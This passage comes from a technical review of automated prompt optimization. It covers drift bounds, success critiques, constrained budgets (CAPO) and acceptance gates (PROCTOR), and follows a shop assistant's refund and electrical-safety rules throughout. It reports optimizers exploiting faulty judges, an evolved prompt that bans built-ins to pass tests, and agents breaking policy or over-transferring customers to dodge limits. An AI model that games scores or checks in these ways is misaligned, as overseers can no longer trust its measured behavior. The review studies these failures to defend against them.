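The obvious remedy is to measure distance from the seed in every round. *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tests this on prompts made of lists of numbers instead of words. Without a constraint, the distance from the starting point grew throughout training and exceeded 0.5 after four or five passes through the data. With a penalty on any distance beyond 0.5, the prompts moved quickly to about 0.5 and stayed there, so a team that sets a cap should expect the final prompt to end up close to it.

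### Limits on behavior

Text limits are popular partly because anyone can count words. Wahi argues that only a limit on behavioral divergence gives a guarantee about the score. Let g be the proxy gap, the average proxy score minus the average true quality. If the scoring error on any single output lies in an interval of width M, then

$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\;\le\; M\sqrt{\frac{d(\pi,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

where d is again the KL divergence between the model's behavior with the old prompt, π₀, and with the new one, π. The proof takes two steps:

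1. The gap is the average scoring error. Shifting a fraction t of the probability from some outputs to others can change that average by at most M times t.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits t to the square root of d/2.

With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the new prompt can add at most 0.1 to the gap. If the score can be off by as much as one point in either direction, M is 2 and the limit is 0.2.

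The shop's judge errs in both directions, marking correct handovers as failures and forbidden promises as successes. Suppose that 15% of conversations concern refunds and that with the seed prompt the assistant promises the money in 0.1% of those. A limit of d = 0.02 would then keep that share below about 5%, so it would have stopped the edit about looking up the order, which raised the share to 80%. But the limit would not protect the electrical rule if faults came up in one conversation out of a thousand, because raising the violation rate in those conversations from 0.1% to 100% would add only 0.007 to d.

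An edit count gives no comparable bound. Changing "Never" to "Always" edits one word, yet if the assistant then promises a refund in 28 of 30 refund conversations, d is about 0.9, more than 40 times the limit. Some measurements also suggest that the size of an edit predicts little about behavior. Across 59 edits in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), the change in a document's length explained 10% of the variance in how much more text the agent had to process, while the change in the number of turns the agent took explained 93%. This evidence concerns net length and the amount of text processed, but a limit on words would have done little to control that amount or the number of turns.

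However, a behavioral limit does not rank optimizers by risk. Wahi shows this in a toy case with three possible outputs. True quality is 0 for all of them, but the faulty proxy gives the second output a score of 1, so the gap between proxy and true quality equals the probability of that output. The old prompt produces each output a third of the time. Optimizer A can keep that behavior or switch to one alternative, and optimizer B has a different alternative.

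| | Alternative probabilities | Divergence from the old prompt | Largest gap within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.33 |
| Optimizer B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Optimizer A can move about 20 times further than Optimizer B, but its alternative leads away from the scoring error, so its largest gap is the one it started with. Optimizer B can barely move, but its only move leads toward the error. The bound still holds, since it allows B a gap of up to 0.415. But a tighter limit is not automatically safer if a flaw lies close to the starting point.

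Wahi makes the same point with a larger calculation over five outputs, using a mathematical stand-in for a prompt optimizer with a fixed budget. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, the optimizer raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.60. When the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the same budget lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. The distributions are invented, not drawn from experiments with language models, so they can't show which case is more common in practice. The shop's refund promises resemble the first case because they were rare before optimization. A habit the model already has, such as stock phrasing that a judge likes, resembles the second.

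### Useful changes that a tight limit blocks

Limits on how far the text may move catch large losses, such as PROCTOR's missing rubric, but it is harder to tell which smaller edits keep the prompt on task. The table lists five edits to the shop's prompt by edit distance from the seed, measured over the whole prompt.

| Edit | Distance from the seed | Serves the shop's intent? |
|---|---|---|
| "Never promise a refund" becomes "Always promise a refund" | 0.01 | no |
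| The assistant may promise a refund after looking up the order | 0.08 | no |
| The electrical rule gains an exception for smoking or sparking appliances | 0.12 | yes |
| A new line says that refunds usually arrive within five working days | 0.18 | no |
| The refund rule becomes a faithful paraphrase | 0.28 | yes |

No cap separates the good edits from the bad ones. A cap of 0.10 allows the two worst edits and blocks the two useful ones, while a cap high enough to allow the paraphrase also allows all the other edits.

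A tight limit does the most harm when the seed prompt is poor. In one task used by Ye and colleagues, the model had to find a rhyme, but the seed prompt told it to replace the first letter of a word with a similar-sounding one. PE2 rewrote this as "Generate a word that rhymes with the input word.", and validation accuracy rose from 35% to 45%. The rewrite takes 24 word edits, so a strictly enforced limit of 15 words would have prevented PE2 from making it in one step. Similarly, a cap of 2.4 times the seed's length would hold prompts evolved from GEPA's one-line HotpotQA seed to about 150 characters, far less than the evolved prompt needed.

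One way to reduce this drawback is to penalize only certain kinds of change. The drift checklist in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) counts drift when a rewrite removes or contradicts a style, object or attribute the user named. Compatible additions don't count, however long they are. In the shop example, a judge using such a checklist would accept the faithful paraphrase and, if it recognized the contradictions, reject both edits that permit promises. It would probably still reject the exception for smoking appliances, which contradicts the electrical rule as written, and accept the line about five working days, which contradicts nothing.

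## Can an optimizer learn which instructions to leave alone?

Freezing protects a clause only if someone has marked it in advance, and a limit on how far the prompt can move from the original treats every word alike. Other methods use test results to estimate which instructions are useful and keep those, on the reasoning that if the model answers a question correctly, something in the prompt may have helped.

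The simplest approach is to ask the optimizing model to preserve what already works. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) instructs the optimizer to keep every example the model already solves solved, and to change the model's solutions as little as possible. A separate instruction tells the optimizer to clean up wording that has become redundant, overly specific or ineffective. The appliance shop's electrical rule could look ineffective if no test conversation involved a fault.

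### A critique of the right answers

Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt Optimization*, describe a more developed method, which they call BReAD there and TRAS in another version of the paper. One round works like this:

1. The model answers a batch of training questions with the current prompt.
2. A failure critique examines the wrong answers and suggests changes, as in most optimizers.
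3. A success critique examines the right answers and names the parts of the prompt that led to them, with the advice to keep those parts.
4. TRAS repeats both critiques several times, and another model call merges them into a summary that favors recurring advice and drops outliers.
5. The optimizing model writes a new prompt from the old one, the batch and the summary.

Nothing checks that the new prompt still contains the parts named in step 3, so the protection is only a request. The instruction not to edit the contract in the stress test by Acharya and colleagues was also a request, but here a model writes a new one each round based on the results.

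Davari and colleagues added TRAS to PromptAgent. On GPT-3.5-turbo with one-sentence starting prompts, the success critique alone raised accuracy by 1.8 to 9.5 points over plain PromptAgent. They call the prompts they transferred to GPT-4o "expert prompts", although an optimizer wrote them. The table shows final accuracy on GPT-4o minus the transferred prompt's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

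| Task | PromptAgent alone | With merged failure critiques | With success critique | With both (TRAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what caused an event | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Naming shapes from drawing code | +16.9 | +21.2 | +23.5 | +26.3 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | −3.5 | −1.6 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Similarity of biomedical sentences | +3.9 | +6.2 | +11.5 | +16.1 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | −1.6 | +2.4 | +5.0 | +7.2 |

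Adding the success critique turned all three of PromptAgent's losses into gains, which is good evidence that the critique prevents some damage. But accuracy also rose on the tasks where there had been no damage, so the critique may help partly by telling the optimizing model more about the task.

TRAS's results also depend on when the success critique begins. Starting from one-sentence prompts, TRAS did poorly if the critique began in the first round or two, because it preserved instructions that were still crude. It did best when the critique began after three or four rounds, depending on the task. With the transferred prompts, the critique had to begin immediately because delaying it lowered accuracy. A team therefore has to judge whether its prompt is already worth preserving, which the method was partly meant to determine.

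### Carrying old sentences forward

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RIOT*, use ordinary code to decide what stays. In each round, their optimizer has a language model write three new versions of the prompt and picks the one with the highest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording is least predictable. It then merges that version with the old prompt, in a step called a text residual connection. The code splits both texts into sentences, computes an embedding of each and compares them:

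$$p_t=\Big\{s\in p_{t-1}:\max_{r\in p^{*}}\cos(s,r)\ge 0.75\Big\}\;\cup\;\Big\{r\in p^{*}:\max_{s\in p_{t-1}}\cos(s,r)<0.5\Big\}$$

Here, p* is the new version, s is a sentence of the old prompt, and r is a sentence of the new one. An old sentence stays if the new version contains a very similar one, and a new sentence is added if the old prompt contains nothing like it. The thresholds produce three outcomes.

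| What the new version does to an old sentence | Highest similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats it or rewords it slightly | 0.75 or more | The old wording stays |
| Rewords it loosely | 0.5 to 0.75 | Neither wording survives |
| Drops it | below 0.5 | The old sentence disappears |

This protects wording against small changes. If a rewrite turned "Never promise a refund" into "Always promise a refund", the two sentences would probably be similar enough for the code to restore the original. Embeddings handle negation poorly, but that does no harm here. The code would probably also undo a good small change, such as the exception for smoking appliances. It also doesn't protect a rule that the new version leaves out, and under the published formula a loose paraphrase can delete a rule altogether.

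For example, the seed prompt for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, had three sentences: a statement of the task, an instruction to think step by step, and a required format for the last line. The final RiOT prompt contains the format sentence word for word but neither of the others. TextGrad kept the first sentence but reworded the format rule.

With GPT-3.5-turbo answering the questions, RiOT had the highest accuracy on four of five reasoning benchmarks. The ablation covers only GSM8K, where removing the residual connection lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 68.8%. But a version that kept the connection and wrote only one candidate per round reached 68.2%, below the 74.8% of TextGrad, the optimizer RiOT builds on. The connection therefore seems to help only together with the selection step, perhaps because it limits the changes made by choosing the least predictable wording. The test had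 100 questions, and the five repeated runs reused one finished prompt, so chance in the search could explain part of these differences.

Accuracy fell by 11.2 points when Zhou and colleagues lowered the threshold until practically every old sentence stayed, the setting that would have protected contract clauses best. When GPT-4o did the merging instead of code, accuracy fell on four of the five benchmarks, and the model tended to change or omit parts of the old prompt it was supposed to keep.

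### Stepping in when rules become longer or narrower

An optimizer can also spoil a prompt by adding too much, as when GEPA filled an agent's prompt with notes about five named benchmark tasks. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, try to stop this kind of growth. They define the inefficiency of a prompt p as

$$\mathcal{I}(p)=|p|\cdot\big(1-\bar s(p)\big)$$

where |p| is the length in tokens and s̄ is the average scope of the rules. The scope of a rule runs from 0 to 1 and says how relevant it is to a typical input. Nobody can compute it exactly, so TextReg relies on a language model's judgment:

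1. Before each rewrite, a model sorts the critiques into general rules, patches for a single case and matters of style. Only general rules go through. A running list of accepted rules shows which ones keep recurring, and the model is more willing to accept those.
2. After a rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the previous one. It steps in if the text has grown by more than 20%, or if a model judges that the changed rules have become narrower.
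3. In that case, the next rewrite comes with advice to merge, shorten or generalize rules. If the advice conflicts with a correction that the task needs, the correction wins.

Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on easy puzzles with three objects and tested them on versions with five and seven objects, using four small open models. TextReg beat TextGrad by an average of 5.4 to 9.0 points on the four harder test sets, partly because TextGrad made the prompts worse. TextReg beat an ordinary step-by-step prompt by about 12 points on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects but by only about 2 on logical deduction.

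Removing the comparison of successive versions lowered accuracy on the harder puzzles with all four models, but slightly raised it on the easy puzzles used for training, from 88.8% to 90.1%. A plain length penalty scored 2 to 8 points lower than TextReg, which suggests that the judgment about narrow rules helps in ways that limiting length alone does not.

That judgment is a risk for contract clauses, because a safety rule for rare cases is narrow by this definition. Suppose the shop's opening line and status line apply to every conversation, the order lookup to 60%, the refund rule to 15% and the electrical rule to one in a thousand. The average scope is then 0.55, and the 67-word prompt has an inefficiency of about 30, counting words instead of tokens. Deleting the electrical rule lowers it to about 17. TextReg never calculates this number, and its instructions forbid removing rules that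 are "clearly beneficial for task correctness", but the electrical rule contributes almost nothing to measured correctness. If a critique pointed out that the status line was missing, the filter might well discard the critique as a formatting issue.

### Warnings that emerged from a search

In the methods so far, people wrote the instructions about what to preserve. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) finds them by search. The instructions given to the optimizing model are also a prompt, so SePO optimizes them too. In each of five generations, the model writes two new versions of its own instructions. SePO scores each version by how much it improves the prompts for a pool of tasks, and adds those that score at least as well as their parent to an archive for later generations.

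The seed instructions told the model to analyze successes and failures but did not mention preserving anything. The best evolved version has five principles, including one headed "Preserve What Works". It tells the optimizing model not to override the original prompt's existing abilities and to make "targeted additions rather than sweeping structural overhauls". The evolved version also tells the model to look for cases that the old prompt solved and the new one fails. The search favored such warnings only because they led to better task prompts, so they independently support the idea behind TRAS.

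SePO averaged 76.4% on five benchmarks, including competition math, science questions and programming, compared with 71.9% for the hand-written task prompts and 70.4% for TextGrad. When Tao and colleagues went back to the hand-written optimizer instructions, the average was 74.9%, so the evolved instructions account for about 1.4 of the 4.5 points gained over the hand-written task prompts. No experiment removed only the warning about working behavior, so its share of that gain is unknown.

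### Rules that earn no score

All these results measure task performance, nearly always as accuracy. They show that protecting what works can raise the score, but a contract clause may leave the score unchanged or lower it.

The shop's refund rule lowers the seed prompt's score, since 30 of the prompt's 80 recorded failures are correct handovers. SePO shows its optimizing model 16 examples at a time, about half of them failures. About three of the eight failures in such a batch would be correct handovers, and none of the eight successes would involve a refund. In TRAS, the failure critique would then be based partly on examples that count against the refund rule, while the success critique would have no examples that support the rule.

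After the edit that permits refund promises, a success critique would recommend keeping the permission, against the shop's interests. Restoring the old rule would break 24 of 144 solved cases. That is a drift of 17% by the formula of Chen and colleagues, above the 10% at which their optimizer stops.

SePO's prompts contain a real instruction of this kind. The evolved prompt for a set of Python exercises forbids the built-in functions `max` and `min`, because some of the test programs overwrite them. The ban presumably helps the code pass those tests, so a method that keeps whatever raises the score would keep it, even though few programmers would want it in ordinary work.

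The electrical rule, by contrast, doesn't affect the score on most test sets, so neither critique in TRAS is likely to mention it. It survives only if the rewriting model happens to copy it. Rules like this often do survive. The contract clauses that didn't affect the score in the stress test stayed unchanged, and Han and Kim found no support for their broad hypothesis that optimization erodes unscored requirements. But copying is only a tendency of the rewriting model, and an instruction to shorten the prompt could easily override it.

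None of the four methods has been tested with a rule that the score doesn't reward. Most of the seed prompts were a sentence or a short paragraph, and the rule they stated most firmly was the answer format, which the grader needs to find the answer. The expert prompts in the TRAS experiment were richer, but an earlier search had already selected them for accuracy. SePO's archive admits only versions that score well, so it seems to place no limit on changes to the original behavior that the score doesn't measure, although Tao and colleagues argue that it prevents them. They add that any safety-relevant use would need tests of safety as well as capability.

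The stress test by Acharya and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an optimizer can learn which instructions to leave alone. Their critique model also comments on what works, yet the search almost never kept the wording of POLICY-1 when it could edit the clause. Such comments may be weaker than a dedicated success critique. A direct test would run TRAS on the same contract with and without the success critique and count how often the model still escalates.

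## Can requirements that the score ignores be made binding?

Learning from the score can't protect a rule that doesn't affect the score. A more direct approach is to measure compliance with each rule separately and reject any prompt that falls below a set level, however well it does on the task. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, 2026) presents a prompt optimizer built on this idea.

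### A budget for each requirement

In CAPO, each requirement becomes a cost, a number that rises as compliance gets worse. The team gives each cost a budget, the highest average it will accept. The optimizer then looks for

$$\max_{p}\; R(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(p)\le\tau_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

where R is the average task reward with prompt p, C_i is the average cost for requirement i, and τ_i is its budget. A prompt that meets every budget is called feasible.

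Each requirement can have its own test cases. The appliance shop could write 50 conversations about faults to test its electrical rule, so the rule would count fully even though faults are rare.

### Why fixed weights and Pareto ranking miss budgets

The usual way to combine a reward with costs is a soft penalty, which subtracts each cost C multiplied by a fixed weight w. The budget τ then has no influence on which prompt scores highest. Even if the team subtracts w(C − τ) instead, the term wτ is the same for every prompt and cancels out of any comparison. The weight determines how much extra reward makes up for a violation, but it doesn't limit the number of violations.

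Finding the right weight therefore takes trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a neural network that had to have at least half of its connections removed, and finding a suitable weight took seven training runs. They add that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, while raising a budget visibly changes the requirement. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that when a program picks the best of several model responses, weights that are too low let harmfulness exceed its limit, and weights that are too high reduce helpfulness unnecessarily. Dong and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B itself with fixed penalties. Under the stricter penalties, an airline agent met every budget but completed none of its test tasks.

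Pareto ranking needs no weights. It discards a prompt only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. But this comparison doesn't use the budgets either. The prompt with the highest reward always survives, however often it breaks the rules, and every surviving prompt may exceed at least one budget.

### Multipliers that respond to violations

CAPO replaces the fixed weights with multipliers that change during the search. It ranks prompts by

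$$J(p,\lambda)=R(p)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\big(C_i(p)-\tau_i\big)$$

where λ_i is the multiplier for requirement i. After each round it adjusts every multiplier:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[0,\,\lambda_{\max}]}\Big(\lambda_i+\beta\,\big(\hat C_i-\tau_i\big)\Big)$$

Here Ĉ_i is the measured cost of the current top prompt, β controls how fast the multiplier changes, and the clip keeps the multiplier between zero and a cap. The multiplier rises when the constraint is violated and falls when there is slack.

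On the customer-service tasks, one round goes as follows:

1. CAPO scores the prompts in its pool and picks four as parents, favoring those with a high J.
2. A critic model summarizes each parent's task failures and violations, grouped by requirement.
3. A rewriting model produces two new versions of each parent. It also receives the multipliers, with the instruction to concentrate on the requirements with the largest ones.
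4. CAPO scores the new versions, updates the multipliers and keeps the six best prompts.

Suppose the budget for breaking a rule is 5% of cases. Prompt A has a reward of 0.80 and breaks the rule in 25% of cases, while prompt B has a reward of 0.72 and breaks it in 5%. A exceeds the budget by 20 percentage points, and B stays within it.

| Multiplier | J for prompt A | J for prompt B | Preferred |
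|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.78 | 0.72 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.72 | 0.72 | tie |
| 1 | 0.80 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.72 | B |

If the multiplier starts at 0.1 and β is 0.5, each round in which A leads adds 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.1, so the multiplier rises to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.4, where A and B tie. If A wins the tie, the multiplier rises to 0.5, A's score drops to 0.70 and B takes the lead. B meets the budget exactly, so the multiplier stays at 0.5. CAPO itself uses a starting multiplier of 1 and a β of 4, so B would lead from the start.

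The combined score can still miss the best feasible prompt. If the shop relaxes the budget to 10%, the best feasible prompt might be a prompt C with a reward of 0.73 and a violation rate of 10%. But A outranks C whenever the multiplier is below about 0.47, and B outranks C whenever it is above 0.2, so C never comes first. The multiplier would rise while A led and fall while B led. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a weighted sum can only reach points on the outer edge of the trade-off curve, and C lies where the curve bends inward. They do reach such a point in a smooth mathematical example by damping the multiplier's movements, but a search over separate texts has no continuous range between A and B in which to settle. A team can avoid the problem by choosing the feasible prompt with the highest reward from all those the search tried.

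### Results with customer-service agents

Dong and colleagues tested CAPO mainly on TAU2-bench, in which simulated customers ask an airline, retail or telecom agent for help. The agent has to use tools and follow a written policy. The reward was the share of tasks completed. The three quantities to keep low were transfers to human staff, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and the length of the system prompt, which could not exceed 5,000 characters.

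The competitors were GEPA, ProTeGi (which the paper calls APO) and MOPO. GEPA and ProTeGi used equal fixed weights, MOPO used Pareto ranking, and all three received the same measurements of every cost. Each of the three domains had two task models, making six combinations. CAPO met every budget in all six, while the seed prompt, GEPA and ProTeGi each did so in one, and MOPO in none. A CAPO variant that chose parents without favoring high scores met every budget in three. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed.

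| Domain and task model | Seed prompt | Best competing optimizer | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 25.0 (feasible) | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 57.5 | 55.0 |
| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 40.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 75.0 |

None of the competing prompts in the third column met all the budgets. Staying within the budgets lowered the score by as much as 20 points in the airline domain with GPT-5.1, but did not lower it in the telecom domain. Dong and colleagues write that their best feasible prompt never did worse than the seed, but in their results for that airline agent, the score fell from 55% to 45%.

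Telling the optimizer about the budgets was not enough. When the researchers put the limits into its instructions without updating any multipliers, the airline agent made 207% more tool calls than the reference, against a budget of 105%. In the stress test by Acharya and colleagues, the instruction not to edit the contract failed in a similar way. A version of the method that ignored the size of each violation met the budgets in retail and telecom, but completed only 42.5% and 22.5% of the tasks, compared with 55% and 50% for the full method.

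The researchers also built DCAPO, which trains the rewriting model by reinforcement learning and leaves the agent's model unchanged. It met every budget in all three domains with two sizes of Qwen3 as the agent. A rewriter trained on telecom tasks reduced the excess tool calls in retail and airline tasks in a single round, but not enough to meet either budget.

### Results with a chatbot and private data

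In a second study, a chatbot had to solve school math problems within four limits. It could exceed 512 characters in at most 15% of its math answers, comply with at most 5% of harmful requests, refuse at most 12% of harmless ones, and get at most 10% of letter-counting questions wrong. The seed prompt solved 93.0% of the math problems, but 78% of its answers were too long. The two CAPO versions met all four limits and solved 92.2% and 89.8%, so meeting the limits lowered accuracy by about one to three points.

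Each of the three competitors exceeded only the budget for refusing harmless requests. ProTeGi refused 16 of 128 requests (12.5%), one more than the budget allowed.

A length budget can also cause drift. Dong and colleagues measured the length of math answers only, but their winning prompt limits every response to 512 characters, so a user who asked for a cover letter would get a few sentences. ProTeGi's prompt had a similar limit but let users ask for more detail.

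The third study used PUPA, the private-data task from the GEPA experiments. CAPO's better version scored 78.9, compared with 46.1 for the seed prompt. GEPA scored 83.3 but missed the budget. However, the budget applied to a separate instruction-following test, and it allowed the model to break 60% of the instructions. Privacy was part of the reward, so the optimizer could still trade it against answer quality.

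### What a met budget does not guarantee

A prompt that meets its budget on a test set may exceed it in use. The airline results come from 20 test tasks. CAPO's prompt for GPT-5-mini used 104.9% extra tool calls against a budget of 105%, with a standard error of about 9 points, so a different 20 tasks could easily have put it over budget. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which adjusts a model's weights under similar limits, reports that all the thresholds held on the training data but performance shifted slightly on test data.

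The search also depends on accurate measurements. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the costs that drive the multipliers, the airline and telecom prompts no longer met their budgets. They also tried four values of β, and only the default produced prompts that met the budgets in both domains. When they used nine constraints instead of three on the airline tasks, the prompts kept violating the limits on tool use and verbosity.

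Setting a limit that no prompt can meet can make an agent's other behavior worse. When the researchers cut the airline agent's allowance for extra tool calls to 50%, the multiplier rose to its cap and no prompt met the limit. The final prompt avoided further tool calls by transferring customers to human staff 95 times per 100 conversations, compared with 20 to 30 times under looser limits.

The budgets in these experiments are also a poor guide to what a business would want, because the researchers set each one relative to the seed prompt's own result on the same measure. The transfer budget ranged from 5 per 100 conversations for one retail agent to 80 for one airline agent. The policy requires some transfers. In the shop's test set, 15 of every 100 conversations have to go to the refunds team, so an agent could meet a budget of 5 only by breaking the refund rule.

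### Deriving requirements from the prompt

CAPO enforces only the requirements that someone has listed and can measure. Several tools now automatically extract requirements from the prompt as rules. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a prompt into a list of short, checkable rules about the output, and then to write test inputs that try to make a model break them. Another model judges whether each output complies with the prompt, not whether the answer is correct.

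The extracted list can also expose ambiguity. One of their prompts asks for a word's part of speech and says "Return only the part of speech tag." Some models added an explanation, apparently because they took the sentence to forbid only the full name of the tag. A prompt's author who reads the extracted rule can notice the ambiguity and reword the prompt.

Rule-extraction tools differ in how closely they follow the text. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) extracts only rules stated explicitly in the prompt, the tool descriptions or the user's task. The extraction prompt in *EDGEGEN* (2026) requires an exact number of rules regardless of the document's contents, so the tool could omit rules from a long policy or add unintended ones to a short policy.

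Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *AgenTest*, using the same three TAU2-bench domains as Dong and colleagues. Their program extracts rules from the system prompt, the tool definitions and a language model's general knowledge of the business. To avoid omissions, it finds the passages of the prompt that no rule cites and has a model reconsider each one. It then splits every rule into scenarios, each with a condition, a trigger and a required behavior. For the shop, one scenario might be that if an order arrived broken and the customer demands a refund, the assistant must pass the request on and promise nothing.

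### How complete the lists are

The program had 369 rules, 56% of them from outside the prompt. After the rules were split into 551 scenarios, two reviewers judged 88% of the scenarios correct, with 91% correct for those from the prompt and 81% for those from general knowledge. Some of the incorrect scenarios forbade things that the business allows, such as exchanging an item for a duplicate. Making such a rule binding would force the optimizer to make the agent worse.

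Quan and colleagues tested agents on two models against these scenarios and found violations in 89 of them with one model and 121 with the other. In 45 and 44 of these cases, the rule was in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions. One agent added a bag to another customer's reservation and charged that customer's card, because it had not been told that the person asking had to be the owner. A list drawn from the prompt alone would have missed this requirement.

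It is easier to check that the listed rules are correct than that none are missing, since nobody has a full list to compare with. The best evidence on completeness is indirect. Three other testing methods found violations that AgenTest had not triggered, 20 on one model and 25 on the other, and all were of rules already on its list. This is encouraging, but two of the methods generate their tests from the same policies and may miss the same rules.

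Tests can miss violations of a rule even when it is on the list. On one model, tests with a cooperative simulated customer exposed only 6 scenarios in which the agent broke a rule. The total rose to 89 when the customers varied their behavior, for instance by consenting before the agent had given the details or by narrowly failing a condition. Violations measured only with cooperative customers could therefore stay within the allowed limit while the agent broke the rule with others. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the violation left no trace in the final database. TAU2-bench grades mainly by that final state, so CAPO's reward could count some of these runs as successes.

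Teams can also check whether their tests cover every requirement in the prompt. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, split a prompt into requirements and direct an open model's attention to one at a time. If this makes the model more confident that a given test follows from the prompt, the test counts as covering that requirement. Coverage is the share of requirements with at least one such test. If none of the shop's 200 conversations concerned a fault, coverage of its five-line prompt would be at most 0.8. In experiments on code generation, tests written to raise this coverage found 49% and 57% of the bugs in two benchmarks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by ordinary code coverage. Nobody seems to have tried the measure on agents' prompts.

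People still have to decide which requirements outside the text matter. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements for three tasks from published prompts, a language model's brainstorming and an analysis of errors, and kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important. Models met an unstated requirement almost perfectly in 41% of cases. But when a newer version replaced the model, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

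An optimizer could therefore delete a rule that the current model follows anyway without changing any measured violations, and the problem would appear only after a model update. Writing every requirement into the prompt does not solve this, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as their number grew. Measuring violations separately avoids this trade-off because a team can test a requirement that the prompt never mentions. At Nubank, a limit on replies sent without looking up the customer's data would have exposed the change in behavior when the team switched models.

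Some requirements are harder to make binding this way. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares an agent's behavior with its prompts in a randomized trial. Rules that can be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, changed what the agent did. Rules about its manner, such as not being overly agreeable, had only a partial effect or none. The shop could easily set a length limit for "brief", but whether a reply is "friendly" would depend on a judge's taste.

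Rules taken from the prompt also carry over its mistakes, such as the shop's unintended ban on telling a customer to unplug a smoking toaster.

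## What can held-out tests and acceptance gates catch?

A budget covers only the requirements a team has listed and can measure, while acceptance gates check every edit an optimizer proposes. The system applies or keeps an edit only if it passes. Teams often combine gates with a held-out set, test cases whose contents the optimizer never sees. Wahi built both into PROCTOR and counted what they stopped.

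### One edit's path through PROCTOR

PROCTOR divides the work among four roles, so no component can both propose an edit and apply it. The Orchestrator, a coordinating agent, is the only one that can run tests, read and write files, or change the prompt. The Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher are language-model calls without tools. They receive only the text the Orchestrator passes to them and start each round with no record of earlier ones.

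Suppose the appliance shop used PROCTOR, and the search arrived at the edit that lets the assistant promise a refund once it has looked up the order. The edit would go through these steps:

1. The Orchestrator tests the current prompt and sends the failed training conversations to the Critic, along with the judge's verdicts. They include correct handovers of refund requests, which the judge counts as unsolved.
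2. The Critic diagnoses the failures. Wahi forbids it to suggest wording, because a model that does both jobs can invent a diagnosis that justifies its edit.
3. The Optimizer drafts the new refund rule as a small patch.
4. Ordinary code runs four checks. The patch may normally change at most two instructions and add at most one example. It must not tell the agent to read files, search, run commands or call other services. The patched prompt must still load correctly and keep its declared output format.
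5. The Teacher reads the patch and grades whether it generalizes, fits the prompt's structure, is concise, and gives instructions that the agent can carry out.
6. The Orchestrator applies the patch and reruns the training conversations.

If M is 1 when patch p passes the code checks, T is 1 when the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases, then the rule for changing the current prompt S is

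$$\text{apply } p \text{ if } M(p)=T(p)=1,\qquad \text{keep } p \text{ if } R(S\oplus p)\ge R(S)$$

where S ⊕ p is the patched prompt. A failed code check is final, even if the Teacher would have approved the patch. After a rejection, the Optimizer receives the reason and can revise the patch up to three times. If the pass rate falls in step 6, the Critic examines the newly failed cases and the Optimizer tries to repair the patch. If that fails too, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

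The checks also run in order of token use, from lowest to highest. In the one run for which Wahi recorded full token use, the three language-model roles used about 15,000 tokens and the 100-case test suite used about 45 million.

The refund edit would probably pass every step because it changes one instruction, adds no example, leaves the status line alone and raises the pass rate. The Teacher might grade it low, but none of the four qualities it grades is directly about whether an existing ban still holds.

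The scan for tool instructions, however, could block a good edit. PROCTOR's agents work without tools, so an instruction to fetch something is always suspect there. But the shop's assistant has to look up orders, and Gupta and colleagues restored the customer-data lookup at Nubank with an instruction of this kind.

### What the gates stopped

Over about fifty rounds on ten test suites, Wahi logged 13 occasions when a gate rejected or reversed something.

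| What happened | Count | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | Rerunning the tests |
| New text told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | Scan for tool instructions |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 | Cap on examples |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | Code check |
| An agent passed an impossible test case | 1 | Canary case |

Some of these events are weak evidence of how well the gates handle ordinary edits. The placeholder incident dates from an early prototype, and a human audit may have caught it. The two patches with too many examples occurred because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples per round, while the code allowed only one.

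Some of the six reversals may have been false alarms, because PROCTOR reverses an edit after any fall in the pass rate, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case. Wahi gives figures only for the worst reversal, where the fall was far too large to be chance.

The log also can't show what the gates missed, because Wahi reports no separate audit of the edits that PROCTOR kept. No gate intervened in the run on the largest suite, which Wahi describes as the ordinary case.

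### The reviewer's own mistakes

The Teacher had approved all six edits that later lowered a pass rate. According to Wahi, this happened because the Teacher grades text, and reading a patch can't establish how the agent will behave with it.

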